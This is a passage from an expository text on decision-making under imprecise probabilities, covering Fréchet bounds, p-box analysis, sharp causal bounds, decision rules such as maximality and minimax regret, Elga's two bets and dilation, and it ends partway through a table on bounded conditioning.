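The limits on the share of black spheres in Pittarelli's container, 0.3 and 0.6, come from the same formula.

If the organisers require at least a 65% chance that both lorries arrive on time, the concert can go ahead. If they require 75%, the limits don't settle the matter. Multiplying 0.9 by 0.8 gives 0.72, which falls short of 75%, but this assumes the two arrivals are independent. The same storm might delay both lorries, and in that case the chance that both arrive on time would be higher than 0.72.

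The lower limit falls quickly as the number of events grows. If ten things must all go right and each has a probability of 0.99, the probability that they all do is at least 0.90. If each has a probability of 0.9, the lower limit is zero.

There are similar limits on the probability that at least one of two events happens:

max(a, b) ≤ probability of at least one ≤ min(1, a + b)

*As Good as it Gets* (2026) applies probability bounds to an ideal doctor who always knows which treatment would work for each patient. If one treatment cures 40% of patients and another cures 30%, this doctor would cure between 40% and 70%. The figure is 70% if no patient would respond to both treatments, and 40% if everyone who responds to the weaker treatment also responds to the stronger. A hospital may be willing to pay for a test that matches patients with treatments only if the cure rate would rise above 75%.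 It can reject the test without knowing how responses to the two treatments are related.

### Probability bound analysis

Models of costs and risks often have many uncertain inputs, and analysts may know only a few facts about each. Probability bound analysis describes each such input with a probability box, or p-box. For every possible value, the box gives a lower and an upper limit on the probability that the input is at or below that value. Iskandar introduced the method to cost-effectiveness models in health care in *Probability bound analysis* (2020). Many applications assume that the inputs are independent. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (Iskandar, 2026) removes the need for that assumption.

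In the 2026 paper's example, an inspector decides how many animals in an imported herd to test for a disease. Testing costs money, a positive result means destroying the herd, and an undetected infection can cause an outbreak. The probability of infection is between 0.0002 and 0.0032, with a median of 0.0016. An outbreak costs between 5 and 20 million, with a mean of 10 million. On average, the test detects 85% of infected animals and clears 90% of healthy ones, and both rates have exact distributions.

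The calculation has four steps:

1. Build a p-box for each input that has no exact distribution.
2. Divide each input's probability into 20 slices of 5%, and find the range of values that each slice could contain. The lowest slice of outbreak costs runs from 5 million to about 10.26 million. If it reached any higher, the other 95% would be so expensive that the mean would exceed 10 million.
3. Take every combination of slices, 160,000 in all, and find the lowest and highest expected loss in each.
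4. Distribute probability over the combinations. If the inputs are independent, each combination gets the product of its slices' probabilities. If their relationship is unknown, a computer searches every distribution that still gives each slice its 5%.

The worked calculation is for a plan to test ten animals. Iskandar repeats the analysis under eleven sets of assumptions about dependence, four of which appear here.

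| Assumption about dependence | Median expected loss, in millions | Probability that the expected loss exceeds 3 million |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs independent | 0.308 to 2.912 | 0 to 0.477 |
| Infection correlated with outbreak cost, and the two accuracy measures with each other | 0.308 to 2.884 | 0 to 0.463 |
| Relation between infection and outbreak cost unknown | 0.308 to 3.024 | 0 to 0.502 |
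| Relation between the disease inputs and the accuracy measures unknown | 0.308 to 3.080 | 0 to 0.525 |

Suppose an agency accepts a plan if the probability in the last column is at most 50%. It would accept this plan if all the inputs were independent, but it couldn't decide using the bounds in the last row. The lower limit is zero in every row, so the agency could never reject the plan on this evidence.

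Conventional analyses, which give every input an exact distribution, put the median loss between 1.38 and 1.45 million in all eleven cases. But the evidence allows a median anywhere from about 0.3 to 3.1 million, so this close agreement makes the result look more reliable than it is. Most of the range's width comes from how little is known about each input, since the range is already wide when all the inputs are independent.

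Iskandar suggests comparing plans by interval dominance, maximality or a more cautious rule based only on worst cases, and leaves the choice to the decision-maker. Plans for the same herd share most of their uncertain inputs, so bounding the difference in loss between two plans can settle more choices than comparing their separate loss ranges, as the previous section explains.

The method can require a lot of computation. Twenty inputs with only five slices each would produce about 95 trillion combinations. It also assumes the facts about each input are correct. Iskandar warns that if the evidence is biased, the results may be misleading however cautious the bounds are.

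### The best outcome for an individual

Kawakami and Tian's rule chooses the action most likely to give an individual the best outcome. A randomised trial measures only how often each treatment works, so it can't show this probability directly.

Suppose A works for 70% of patients and B for 40%. Each letter in the table is an unknown share of patients:

| | B would work | B would fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
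| A would work | a | b | 0.7 |
| A would fail | c | d | 0.3 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |

A share b of patients would do better on A, and a share c would do better on B. The Fréchet limits put b between 0.3 and 0.6, and c between 0 and 0.3. But b − c is exactly 0.3, because patients who would recover on either treatment count equally towards both success rates. A is therefore more likely than B to be the better treatment for a patient, even though the trial doesn't determine either share.

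With more than two possible outcomes, the difference is no longer fixed. Suppose a third of patients would score 10 on A, a third 20 and a third 30, while the scores on B would be 12, 22 and 32, again for a third each. At least two patterns fit these figures:

| Score on A | Score on B if patients keep their rank | Score on B in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 32 |
| 20 | 22 | 12 |
| 30 | 32 | 22 |

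B's average is 2 points higher in both patterns, but B is better for every patient in the first and for only a third of patients in the second.

Kawakami and Tian use a general formula for such limits. Let F_A(y) be the share of patients who would score y or less on A, and F_B(y) the share on B. Then:

probability that B is better ≥ the largest value of F_A(y) − F_B(y)

probability that B is better ≤ 1 − the largest value of F_B(y) − F_A(y)

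In the example, a third of patients score 10 or less on A and nobody does on B, so at least that third must do better on B. The upper limit on the share who do better on B is 1.

These limits require one assumption, exogeneity, meaning that the treatment patients received is unrelated to how they would respond to each treatment. Random assignment ensures this. To get an exact probability, Kawakami and Tian add rank invariance, the assumption that a patient in the top 10% on one treatment would be in the top 10% on every other. This would be false if the patients who did best on one treatment tended to do worst on another.

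They apply both methods to data on 35 heart-surgery patients, who had one of three systems for circulating blood outside the body. The outcome is a measure of blood clotting after surgery relative to before.

| System | Probability of being best, with rank invariance | Bounds without it |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.49 | 0 to 0.62 |
| H | 0.30 | 0 to 0.83 |
| S | 0.22 | 0 to 0.62 |

With rank invariance, system B ranks first. Without it, the bounds don't rule out any of the three systems, so the choice of B depends entirely on that assumption. Even with rank invariance, the evidence is weak, because the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval for B's 0.49 runs from 0.18 to 0.82.

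The bounds may also be wider than necessary. The best system must beat both of the others, so Kawakami and Tian bound each comparison separately and combine the results with the Fréchet inequalities. The separate comparisons may not be able to reach their extreme values at the same time. They note that with three or more actions, these bounds are not generally the tightest possible.

### Linear programs

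Linear programming avoids this loss by using all the information together. The analyst lists every possible combination of the unknown facts, gives each an unknown probability, and expresses the available information as equations or inequalities in those probabilities. A computer then finds the smallest and largest values that the quantity of interest can take while satisfying all of these constraints.

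For treatments A and B with success rates of 70% and 40%, the unknowns are the four shares a, b, c and d. None can be negative, and:

a + b + c + d = 1

a + b = 0.7

a + c = 0.4

Minimising b gives 0.3 and maximising it gives 0.6. Researchers call these bounds sharp, meaning that they are as tight as the information allows, because each is the value of b in at least one set of shares that fits all the facts. For example, b is 0.6 when a is 0.1, c is 0.3 and d is 0.

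Each further assumption adds a line to the program:

| Added assumption | Share who would do better on A |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| At most 5% would do better on B | 0.3 to 0.35 |
| Nobody would do better on B | exactly 0.3 |
| At most 25% would do better on A | impossible |

In the last row, no set of shares fits both the trial and the assumption. Hashimoto, Kawakami and Tian (2026) explain in *Bounds and Identification of Joint Probabilities of Potential Outcomes and Observed Variables* that a researcher who gets this result should withdraw or revise the assumptions. The check can catch only assumptions that contradict the data, so a false assumption that fits the data would produce narrow bounds and no warning.

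Hashimoto and colleagues study students at two Portuguese schools. They ask, among other things, whether a student who studied for more than ten hours a week and got a high score would have done worse with less study. With four levels of study and three bands of scores, the program has 324 unknowns. An analyst could add an assumption, for example that at least 99.5% of students would do no worse with more than ten hours than with five to ten. *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation* (2026) shows that in a related problem, grouping the combinations gives a smaller program with exactly the same minimum and maximum.

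One linear program isn't always enough. If two unknown probabilities must be independent, the program has to multiply them together, and the problem is no longer linear. Bellot (2026), in *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds*, works out when a single linear program gives sharp bounds for a broad class of problems that a diagram of causes and effects can describe. In an illustration with job-training data, the paper assumes that training never leaves anyone unemployed who would otherwise have had a job. The employment rate if everyone took the training is then between 0.557 and 0.857. A government that required a rate of at least 50% could accept the programme on that basis.

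Bounds don't have to be sharp to settle a decision. Molinari notes that looser bounds are often easier to find and can still show, for example, that a policy does no harm on average. If the looser bounds settle the choice, tighter ones would give the same answer.

### Arithmetic that widens bounds

Careless calculation can leave a decision open even when the information is enough to make it. Suppose a coin's probability of heads, p, is between 0.4 and 0.6, and a player wins if two tosses give heads and then tails. The probability of winning is p(1 − p). Both p and 1 − p lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so multiplying the lower limits and then the upper limits gives a range of 0.16 to 0.36, but the true range is 0.24 to 0.25.

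The product of 0.16 would require heads and tails each to have a probability of 0.4, which is impossible because the two must add up to 1. If the bet is worth taking when the probability of winning is at least 0.2, we can decide using the true range but not the careless one.

One remedy is to rewrite the formula so that the unknown appears only once:

p(1 − p) = 0.25 − (p − 0.5)²

The squared term is between 0 and 0.01, which gives the correct range immediately. When no such formula is available, the analyst can divide the range of p into pieces and calculate the result for each piece separately. Two pieces, 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.6, narrow the result to between 0.20 and 0.30. Ten pieces narrow it to between 0.232 and 0.26.

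Long calculations can lose information in the same way. *Interval Influence Diagrams* (Fertig and Breese, 1989) describes a system that passes probability ranges through a network of related events. Each step gives the tightest ranges the system can express, but it records them separately and drops the connections between them, so the bounds weaken as the steps accumulate. The advantage is that some steps take no more arithmetic than they would with exact probabilities.

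Bounds that are too wide may cost the decision-maker time or money spent on unnecessary research, but they can't settle a decision wrongly.

### Ranges that are too narrow

When people state ranges from judgement, they usually make the opposite error and set them too narrow. In *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors* (1982), Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked people for ranges that they were 98% sure contained the answers to factual questions. Out of 1,000 answers, about 20 should have fallen outside the ranges, but 426 did. Feedback reduced other groups' misses from 34% to 19%, which was still more than nine times the intended rate.

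Experience in the field doesn't seem to prevent the problem. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) analysed more than 13,300 forecasts of stock-market returns by company executives over ten years. The executives gave ranges that should have contained the actual return 80% of the time, but only 36% did. These forecasts were not independent tests, because executives surveyed at the same time were predicting the same market, and a single crash could make nearly all of them wrong. The experiments with factual questions don't have this weakness. *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (Soll and Klayman, 2004) found that people's ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be, and that the size of the error depended heavily on how the experimenters asked for the ranges.

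A range that excludes the true probability can lead to the wrong decision. Take the treatment from earlier sections, with a benefit of 9, a harm of 1 and an action threshold of 0.1. A doctor who is sure that the probability of disease is between 0.02 and 0.08 will not treat. If the true probability is 0.3, the patient's expected utility is 10 × 0.3 − 1 = 2 lower than it would be with treatment. But if the true probability is 0.09, not treating is still the right decision despite the wrong range, because 0.09 is also below the threshold.

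Andrews and Chen's guarantee for certified decisions depends heavily on an accurate error rate. With a default loss of 0.3 and certificates that fail 20% of the time, the expected loss is at most 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.44. If the certificates failed 64% of the time, as often as the executives' ranges did, the limit would rise to about 0.75.

A decision-maker relying on a stated range can test the decision by widening the range. Suppose an expert puts a probability between 0.25 and 0.35, and the threshold is 0.2. If the range is only 40% as wide as it should be, a corrected range with the same midpoint would be 0.175 to 0.425, which includes the threshold and so would leave the decision open. With a threshold of 0.1, the wider range would still settle the decision.

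## What to do when the bounds leave the choice open

Collecting more data can settle an open decision, but people often have to choose before they can do so. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for this situation. Some eliminate only the alternatives that the evidence counts against, which may leave several. Others always select one alternative, but they rely on an attitude to uncertainty, such as caution, that doesn't come from the evidence.

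### Rules that shorten the list

Troffaes compares the main rules on the coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.70. These are his six bets:

| Bet | Heads | Tails | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 | 2.80 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 | 2.88 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | 2.30 |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |
| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 | 2.78 |

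Interval dominance, which compares the bets' ranges of expectations, removes only bet 4, because bet 4's upper expectation of 2.30 is less than the 2.35 that bet 5 pays for certain. Maximality, which compares the bets in pairs, also removes bet 6, because bet 1 is worth at least 0.02 more than bet 6 at every probability in the range.

E-admissibility, a rule associated with Isaac Levi, is stricter. It keeps an alternative only if at least one distribution in the credal set gives it the highest expected utility. This leaves bets 1, 2 and 3. Bet 5 is better than bet 3 only when the probability of heads is below 0.35, and better than bet 2 only when that probability is above 0.4125. No probability meets both conditions, so bet 5 is never the best of the six.

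Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018), in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities*, picture the credal set as a committee of experts, each with an exact probability. An alternative is E-admissible if some expert ranks it first. It is maximal if, for each rival, some expert considers it at least as good, and different experts can defend it against different rivals. An expert who puts heads at 0.3 prefers bet 5 to bet 3, and one who puts it at 0.6 prefers bet 5 to bet 2, but no expert prefers it to both. Jansen and colleagues propose an intermediate rule that keeps an alternative if the experts who defend it nearly agree. Such a rule could keep bet 5, since experts who put heads at 0.35 and 0.4125 would be enough to defend it.

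Troffaes gives a reason for rejecting bet 5. Someone who takes bet 2 with probability 20% and bet 3 with probability 80% can expect 2.4 whether the coin lands heads or tails, which is more than the 2.35 from bet 5. This argument doesn't apply to someone who can't randomise or would object to doing so. Maximality and E-admissibility select the same alternatives when randomising is allowed or when there are only two alternatives. But Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues found that even with randomising, the rules can differ if the credal set excludes part of its boundary, as it would if the probability of heads had to be strictly above 0.28.

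Narrower bounds never bring back an alternative that one of these three rules has removed. But the rules may still leave many alternatives, and E-admissibility doesn't rank those it leaves. One way to rank them is by the share of the credal set over which each is best. Bet 3 is best over about 63% of the range from 0.28 to 0.70, bet 2 over 29% and bet 1 over 8%. Martin Starr proposed in 1966 to choose the alternative with the largest share. This treats every probability in the range as equally likely, which is a further assumption about the coin. As Loui and colleagues point out, a small error in such an assumption can change the decision, just as a small error in an ordinary probability can.

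### Rules that name one alternative

The worst-case rule, or Γ-maximin, picks the alternative with the highest lower expectation, here bet 5. It is the right policy against an opponent who can choose any distribution in the credal set and wants the player to do badly. The best-case rule, or Γ-maximax, picks the alternative with the highest upper expectation, here bet 2.

Troffaes proves that the best-case rule always picks an E-admissible alternative, while the worst-case rule always picks a maximal one. The worst-case choice may not be E-admissible, as with bet 5. Both rules usually give a single answer even when nothing is known about the probabilities. If heads could have any probability from 0 to 1, the worst-case rule would still choose bet 5, and the best-case rule would choose bet 6 for its prize of 4.1.

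The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise in 1951, in notes for the Cowles Commission, a research institute for economics, according to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020). The decision-maker chooses a weight α between 0 and 1 to express optimism, and scores each alternative by:

α × upper expectation + (1 − α) × lower expectation

| Weight on the best case | Choice |
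|---|---|
| Below 1/6 | Bet 5 |
| Between 1/6 and 6/7 | Bet 3 |
| Above 6/7 | Bet 2 |

Bounds on the optimism weight can be enough to decide, just as bounds on a probability can. For example, anyone whose weight is between 0.2 and 0.8 should take bet 3.

Joseph Hodges and Erich Lehmann suggested a similar rule in 1952 for people who have a best guess at the probabilities but don't fully trust it. Each alternative's score is a weighted average of its expected utility under the guess and the utility of its worst possible outcome, where the weight on the expected utility is the person's trust in the guess. If the best guess for the probability of heads is 0.5, bet 3 has an expected utility of 2.5 and a worst outcome of 2, so it scores higher than bet 5 when trust is above 0.7.

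Minimax regret selects the alternative whose largest regret is smallest. An alternative's regret under a distribution is how far its expected utility falls short of the best alternative's under that distribution. For these bets, the largest regret always occurs at one end of the range.

| Bet | Regret at 0.28 | Regret at 0.70 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.76 | 0 | 1.76 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
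| 3 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 1.95 | 0.02 | 1.95 |

The rule chooses bet 5, but this depends on which other bets are available. If bet 2 were withdrawn, the rule would switch to bet 3, even though nobody was going to take bet 2. Bet 5 would then be the best bet at 0.28, and the largest regret for bet 3 would fall to 0.10, while bet 5 would still have a regret of 0.45 at the other end.

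Many theorists consider this a defect, because withdrawing the bet provides no information about the coin. Nehring (2009) defends this kind of dependence in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, arguing that a robust choice is one that holds up against the available alternatives, so it can reasonably change when they do. This defence is more convincing for someone who will have to answer for missed opportunities than for someone who cares only about the payout.

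### When a treatment could help or harm

The worst-case rule and minimax regret often lead to different choices about new treatments. Suppose a treatment changes average welfare by somewhere between −1 and 3, and withholding it changes nothing. Under the worst-case rule, the treatment is withheld, because −1 is worse than 0. Under minimax regret, it is given, because wrongly giving it would lose at most 1, while wrongly withholding it could lose as much as 3.

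If it is possible to treat only some people, minimax regret favours a split. When a share s receives the treatment, the regret is s if the effect is −1 and 3(1 − s) if the effect is 3. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at s = 3/4, and regret is then at most 0.75. If the limits L and U lie on opposite sides of zero, the general formula is:

share to treat = U / (U − L)

In practice, analysts have to estimate the bounds from data. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026) study this problem in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*. In their main example, a government considers a policy that other countries have already tried. In a simple case with one other country, the government assumes that the policy's effects at home and abroad differ by at most 2. If the estimated effect abroad is 1, the estimated range at home is −1 to 3.

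They first prove that every decision rule is admissible, meaning that no other rule does at least as well in every possible situation and better in some. Even the perverse rule of adopting the programme only when the estimate is negative is admissible. When the true effect abroad is close to zero, the effect at home could be positive or negative, and a rule that adopts the programme more often would do better if the effect at home is positive and worse if it is negative. A rival rule that never does worse must therefore adopt the programme as often, on average, as the original rule for every such effect abroad. If the estimates are normally distributed, only an essentially identical rule can do that.

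Admissibility narrows the choice much more when the policy has the same effect at home as abroad. A result from 1956 then rules out every rule except cut-off rules, which adopt the policy when the estimate exceeds a set level.

The second result is that a worst-case decision-maker who chooses a complete rule before seeing the data can do no better than ignore the data and keep the status quo. Never adopting the policy guarantees a change of 0. Because a misleading estimate is always possible, any rule that sometimes adopts the policy has some chance of adopting it when it is harmful, so the rule's worst expected result is below 0. A decision-maker who instead waits for the estimate and then applies the worst-case rule to a range of 1 to 5 will adopt the policy, if sampling error is small enough to ignore.

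Minimax regret does use the data, but it often fails to give a unique answer. If the two countries' effects could differ by more than about 1.25 standard errors of the estimate, infinitely many rules have the smallest possible maximum regret. Two of them give the following shares when the standard error is 0.1:

| Estimate abroad | Range at home | Share treated under a straight-line rule | Share treated under a smooth rule |
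|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 to 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | −1 to 3 | 75% | 73% |
| 2 | 0 to 4 | 100% | 90% |
| 3 | 1 to 5 | 100% | 97% |

Both rules have a maximum expected regret of 1, which occurs when the effect abroad is zero. But at an estimate of 3, the smooth rule leaves 3% of people untreated even though the policy is almost certain to help them. This doesn't count against the smooth rule under minimax regret because the resulting regret is smaller than the maximum.

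Montiel Olea and colleagues recommend the straight-line rule. They prove that, within a broad class of minimax-regret rules, it splits the population over the narrowest range of estimates. It also treats everyone or nobody whenever the estimated range is entirely on one side of zero. If the effects could differ by less than 1.25 standard errors, the best rule is unique and never splits the population. When the evidence comes from one other country, this rule adopts the policy whenever the estimate is positive.

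Some governments can't split a population or would consider it unfair. Christensen, Moon and Schorfheide (2023), in *Optimal Decision Rules when Payoffs are Partially Identified*, rule out splitting and treat everyone when the possible gain is at least as large as the possible loss, as it is with limits of −1 and 3. They also show that inserting estimated limits into this rule can be a mistake. The analyst should instead average the difference between the possible gain and loss over the sampling error.

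For example, suppose the upper limit is 1.8 and two studies each imply a lower limit of −2. When the lower limits differ, the higher one applies. Inserting the estimates gives 1.8 − 2 = −0.2, which is a reason not to treat. Now suppose each lower limit is equally likely to be −1 or −3, independently of the other. The higher one is −1 three times out of four, so it averages −1.5. The average balance is 1.8 − 1.5 = 0.3, which is a reason to treat. In an application to job training for young people in Germany, Christensen and colleagues found that the two methods gave different recommendations for some groups.

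### Accepting more risk of error

Loui and colleagues object to adding a rule such as worst-case or minimax regret when the probability bounds leave the choice open. Each rule is clearly inappropriate in some situations, and nobody has found a reliable way to tell which one to use. They propose keeping expected utility and accepting a higher risk of error until the bounds are enough to determine the choice.

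The procedure starts with the bounds least likely to be wrong. If these leave the choice open, the decision-maker moves to slightly less certain bounds and stops at the first ones that settle it. The stakes limit how uncertain the bounds can be. For example, Loui and colleagues would not use bounds with an error rate of 5% or more for a lottery that pays 20 to 1. If no acceptable bounds settle the choice, the procedure gives no recommendation.

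In their berry example, the 99% bounds leave the choice open and the 75% bounds favour eating. Ranking the alternatives by the midpoints of their 99% ranges gives the opposite answer:

| | Range at 99% | Midpoint | Range at 75% | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eat the berry | −16 to 10 | −3 | 0 to 10 | 5 |
| Leave it | −5.5 to 0 | −2.75 | −3 to −1.5 | −2.25 |

The paper prints −16.8 and −3.4, but its probability limit of 0.35 gives −16 and −3. The ranking is the same either way. All four berries so far were good, so the upper limit stays at 1, and a higher confidence level can only reduce the lower limit. The midpoint for eating therefore depends heavily on an arbitrary choice of confidence level.

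The example is weaker than it looks because its intervals are too narrow. Loui and colleagues attribute them to the Clopper–Pearson method, which calculates exact limits for a proportion. For four successes in four trials, that method gives a lower limit of about 0.27 at 99% confidence and 0.59 at 75%, but the paper gives 0.35 and 0.75. With a lower limit of 0.59, the expected utility of eating the berry could be as low as −6.2, so the choice would still be open. Exact intervals settle the choice only at confidence levels below 50%, which few people would accept when deciding whether to eat an unfamiliar berry.

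For ordinary confidence intervals from a single sample, lowering the confidence level can settle an open decision but can't reverse a settled one. The 75% interval lies inside the 99% interval, so an alternative that is better throughout the wider interval is also better throughout the narrower one. An analyst could therefore be criticised for choosing a level that settles the decision, but can't make an alternative win by trying different levels if the data favour the other.

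But the level at which the search stops overstates how safe the decision is. Suppose an analyst comparing one probability with a threshold is willing to go as low as 75%, and the bounds settle the decision at 97%. With a different sample, the search might have stopped at 76%. The 75% interval also settles any decision settled at a higher level, so the search can go wrong only when that interval misses the true probability. The analyst should therefore report 75%, and should set this minimum before seeing the data. Without a minimum, the interval could shrink almost to a point estimate and would then settle nearly every decision.

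The critic has a stronger case when less certain bounds come from extra assumptions, because those bounds may not lie inside the earlier ones. Loui and colleagues imagine that a berry's appearance puts the probability that it is good between 0.6 and 0.8. If the light is misleading, the range is 0.3 to 0.4. Under their procedure, the agent takes an even bet that the berry is good, because the first range settles the choice without any assumption about the light. Assuming that the light is misleading would reverse the decision. They argue that using the first range carries less risk of error, but that is persuasive only if the agent has real doubts about whether the light is misleading.

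### Elga's two bets

Some philosophers think that these difficulties show that rational people should never have imprecise probabilities. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. It seems reasonable to put the probability that the next object will be toothpaste only somewhere between, say, 10% and 80%. Elga argues that a perfectly rational person would still need an exact figure.

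His argument uses two bets on a single statement, such as "it will rain tomorrow". A person hears about both bets in advance and then must accept or refuse each in turn. The person cares only about money and, between the two bets, learns nothing about the weather.

| | Rain | No rain | Expected gain if rain has a probability of 10% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | $15 | −$5 to $12.50 |
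| Bet B | $15 | −$10 | −$7.50 to $10 |
| Both bets | $5 | $5 | $5 |

Refusing both bets is foolish, because accepting both guarantees $5. Someone with an exact probability never refuses both, because bet A is worth taking when the probability of rain is below 60% and bet B when it is above 40%, so at least one is always worth taking. But a range of 10% to 80% leaves each bet open when it is considered separately, so maximality and E-admissibility allow someone with that range to refuse A and then refuse B.

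Elga considers several ways to prevent this:

- **Betting by the midpoint.** The person acts as if the probability of rain were 45%. But if the evidence is too vague to support an exact probability, it is strange that it should support exact betting odds.
- **Narrowing the range after each choice.** Refusing bet A would commit the person to a probability of at least 60%, and they would then accept bet B. But by the same reasoning, putting on a raincoat would make someone more confident of rain, although choosing a coat is no evidence about the weather.
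- **Following a plan.** A person who refuses bet A also plans to accept bet B. Elga imagines Sally, who cares only about money. When she considers bet B, its possible payouts are the same whether or not she has already refused bet A, so he thinks an earlier plan gives her no reason to choose differently.
- **Judging the whole sequence.** Each refusal is acceptable, but refusing both is not. Elga makes the same objection: Sally's earlier refusal would affect whether she may refuse bet B, although it doesn't affect anything she cares about.

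Elga later found a mistake in his argument. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), he accepts that the argument does not defeat the worst-case rule if the person looks ahead. After accepting bet A, the person will also accept bet B, because this turns a possible loss into a certain $5, but after refusing bet A they will refuse bet B, because it might lose money. A person who foresees this compares $5 with nothing and accepts bet A.

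Other replies defend the more permissive rules. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong. Levi accepted that a rational person might refuse both bets, since nothing obliges them to use the same distribution each time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Elga's reasoning would also show that any two goods can be compared, which seems too strong. Even if every decision rule for imprecise probabilities had some flaw, a range might still describe a person's beliefs most accurately.

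The objection to planning also seems weaker than Elga suggests. If Sally compares complete plans before the first bet, accepting both bets beats refusing both by $5 at every probability of rain, so maximality rules out refusing both. She can then choose any remaining plan and carry it out. The disagreement is about whether she has a reason to keep to her plan when bet B arrives, and that question also arises outside the theory of imprecise probabilities.

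### Information that widens the bounds

New evidence can make a probability less precise, an effect known as dilation. The philosopher Roger White illustrates it with a fair coin and a statement that the observer knows nothing about. Someone who knows whether the statement is true writes it on one side of the coin and its denial on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. Paint hides which side is heads. The coin then lands with the statement facing up.

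Before seeing the result, the observer gives heads a probability of exactly 1/2. If the statement lands face up, the coin shows heads if and only if the statement is true. The probability of heads is then x, the probability that the statement is true, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If the denial lands face up, the probability of heads is 1 − x, which also ranges from 0 to 1. The observer therefore knows in advance that looking at the coin will make the probability of heads completely imprecise.

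This can make free information seem harmful. Suppose a bet pays 3 on heads and loses 1 on tails. Before looking at the information, someone following the worst-case rule expects to gain exactly 1. After looking, their expected gain is between −1 and 3, so they refuse the bet. If they foresaw this, they would pay any amount less than 1 to bet without looking. I. J. Good showed in 1967 that free information never lowers expected utility for someone with exact probabilities. In *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions*, Pedersen and Wheeler use the name "Good's Principle" for the advice to wait for free, relevant evidence before making a final choice.

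Defenders of imprecise probabilities reply that the coin does carry information. To an observer who is 90% sure the statement is true, seeing it face up is strong evidence of heads. It is irrelevant only to someone who gives the statement a probability of exactly 1/2. An observer who knows nothing about the statement can't tell which way the evidence points, and the wide range reflects this. Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that evidence can also make people less opinionated under a much broader class of theories, so abandoning imprecise probabilities might not avoid the problem.

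These replies explain why the probability widens, but someone who follows the worst-case rule still gives up a good bet. Before they look at the coin, the plan "look, then bet whatever the coin shows" has an expected gain of 1 at every value of x, so the rule ranks it above refusing the bet. Once they have looked, the rule ranks refusing above betting, and they abandon the plan.

The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld raised this kind of conflict as an objection to the worst-case rule. *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences* (Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho, 2010) restates one of his examples, in which the rule rejects at later stages the actions that make up the best plan at the start. The paper distinguishes two ways of handling such problems. A resolute decision-maker chooses a complete plan at the start and keeps to it. A consequentialist decides again at each stage,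 considering only what can still happen, and anticipates these later choices from the start. With a single exact probability distribution that gives every outcome some chance, both approaches lead to the same choices.

A resolute person can use the worst-case rule without paying to avoid information, but has to compare every plan at the start. This quickly becomes impractical, because ten successive yes-or-no choices allow 1,024 fixed sequences, and plans that respond to new information add more. The person must also be willing to follow the plan when another action looks better. Kikuti and colleagues adopt the consequentialist approach, partly because people with limited time can't search through every plan.

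### Keeping to the status quo

The economist Truman Bewley proposed in the 1980s that when the bounds leave a choice open, people should keep what they already have. They should switch only to an alternative with higher expected utility under every distribution in the credal set.

For the treatment with an effect between −1 and 3, Bewley's rule gives the same answer as the worst-case rule if nobody is receiving it yet. If patients already receive it, Bewley's rule means continuing it, while the worst-case rule means stopping. Two hospitals with the same evidence and aims could therefore treat similar patients differently because of their past practice. This is easier to defend when switching is expensive or disruptive, but the expected utilities should then include that expense and disruption.

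As long as the credal set stays the same, no sequence of switches under this rule can leave people worse off in expectation than at the start, because each switch is an improvement under every distribution in the set. But they can still miss good opportunities. Someone who applies the rule separately to each of Elga's bets will refuse both and miss a certain $5, because neither bet alone is better than the status quo at every probability of rain. They would accept the bets if they applied the rule to both as a package.

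## How far to tighten the bounds

Narrowing bounds takes time, money or computing power. A decision-maker should stop as soon as the bounds settle the decision, or sooner if the next refinement could not improve the decision enough to justify the resources it would take.

The treatment from earlier sections has a benefit of 9, a harm of 1 and an action threshold of 0.1. If the probability of disease is between 0.08 and 0.13, the advantage of treating, 10p − 1, is between −0.2 and 0.3, so these bounds don't settle whether to treat. A doctor who treats now loses at most 0.2 compared with one who knows the exact probability. A more precise probability is therefore worth at most 0.2, and if the burden of obtaining it would be greater than that, the doctor should treat without it.

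### Solving the heaviest cases first

Some bounds come from an unfinished calculation. *Bounded Conditioning* (Horvitz, Suermondt and Cooper, 1989; online 2013) describes a method for belief networks. A belief network is a diagram of uncertain variables, with an arrow wherever the probability of one depends directly on another. If the connections form loops, an exact calculation can take impractically long.

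Fixing the values of a few well-chosen variables breaks the loops. Each combination of those values is a case that a computer can solve quickly, and the weight of a case is its probability given the evidence. The final answer is the average of the cases' answers, weighted in this way. The computer solves the heaviest cases first. In an unsolved case, the probability of interest could be anything from 0 to 1, so:

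lower bound = sum of weight × answer over the solved cases

upper bound = lower bound + total weight of the unsolved cases

The width of the bounds is therefore equal to the weight of the cases not yet solved. Suppose the first three cases have weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1:

| Case | Weight | Probability of disease in this case | Bounds after solving it | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
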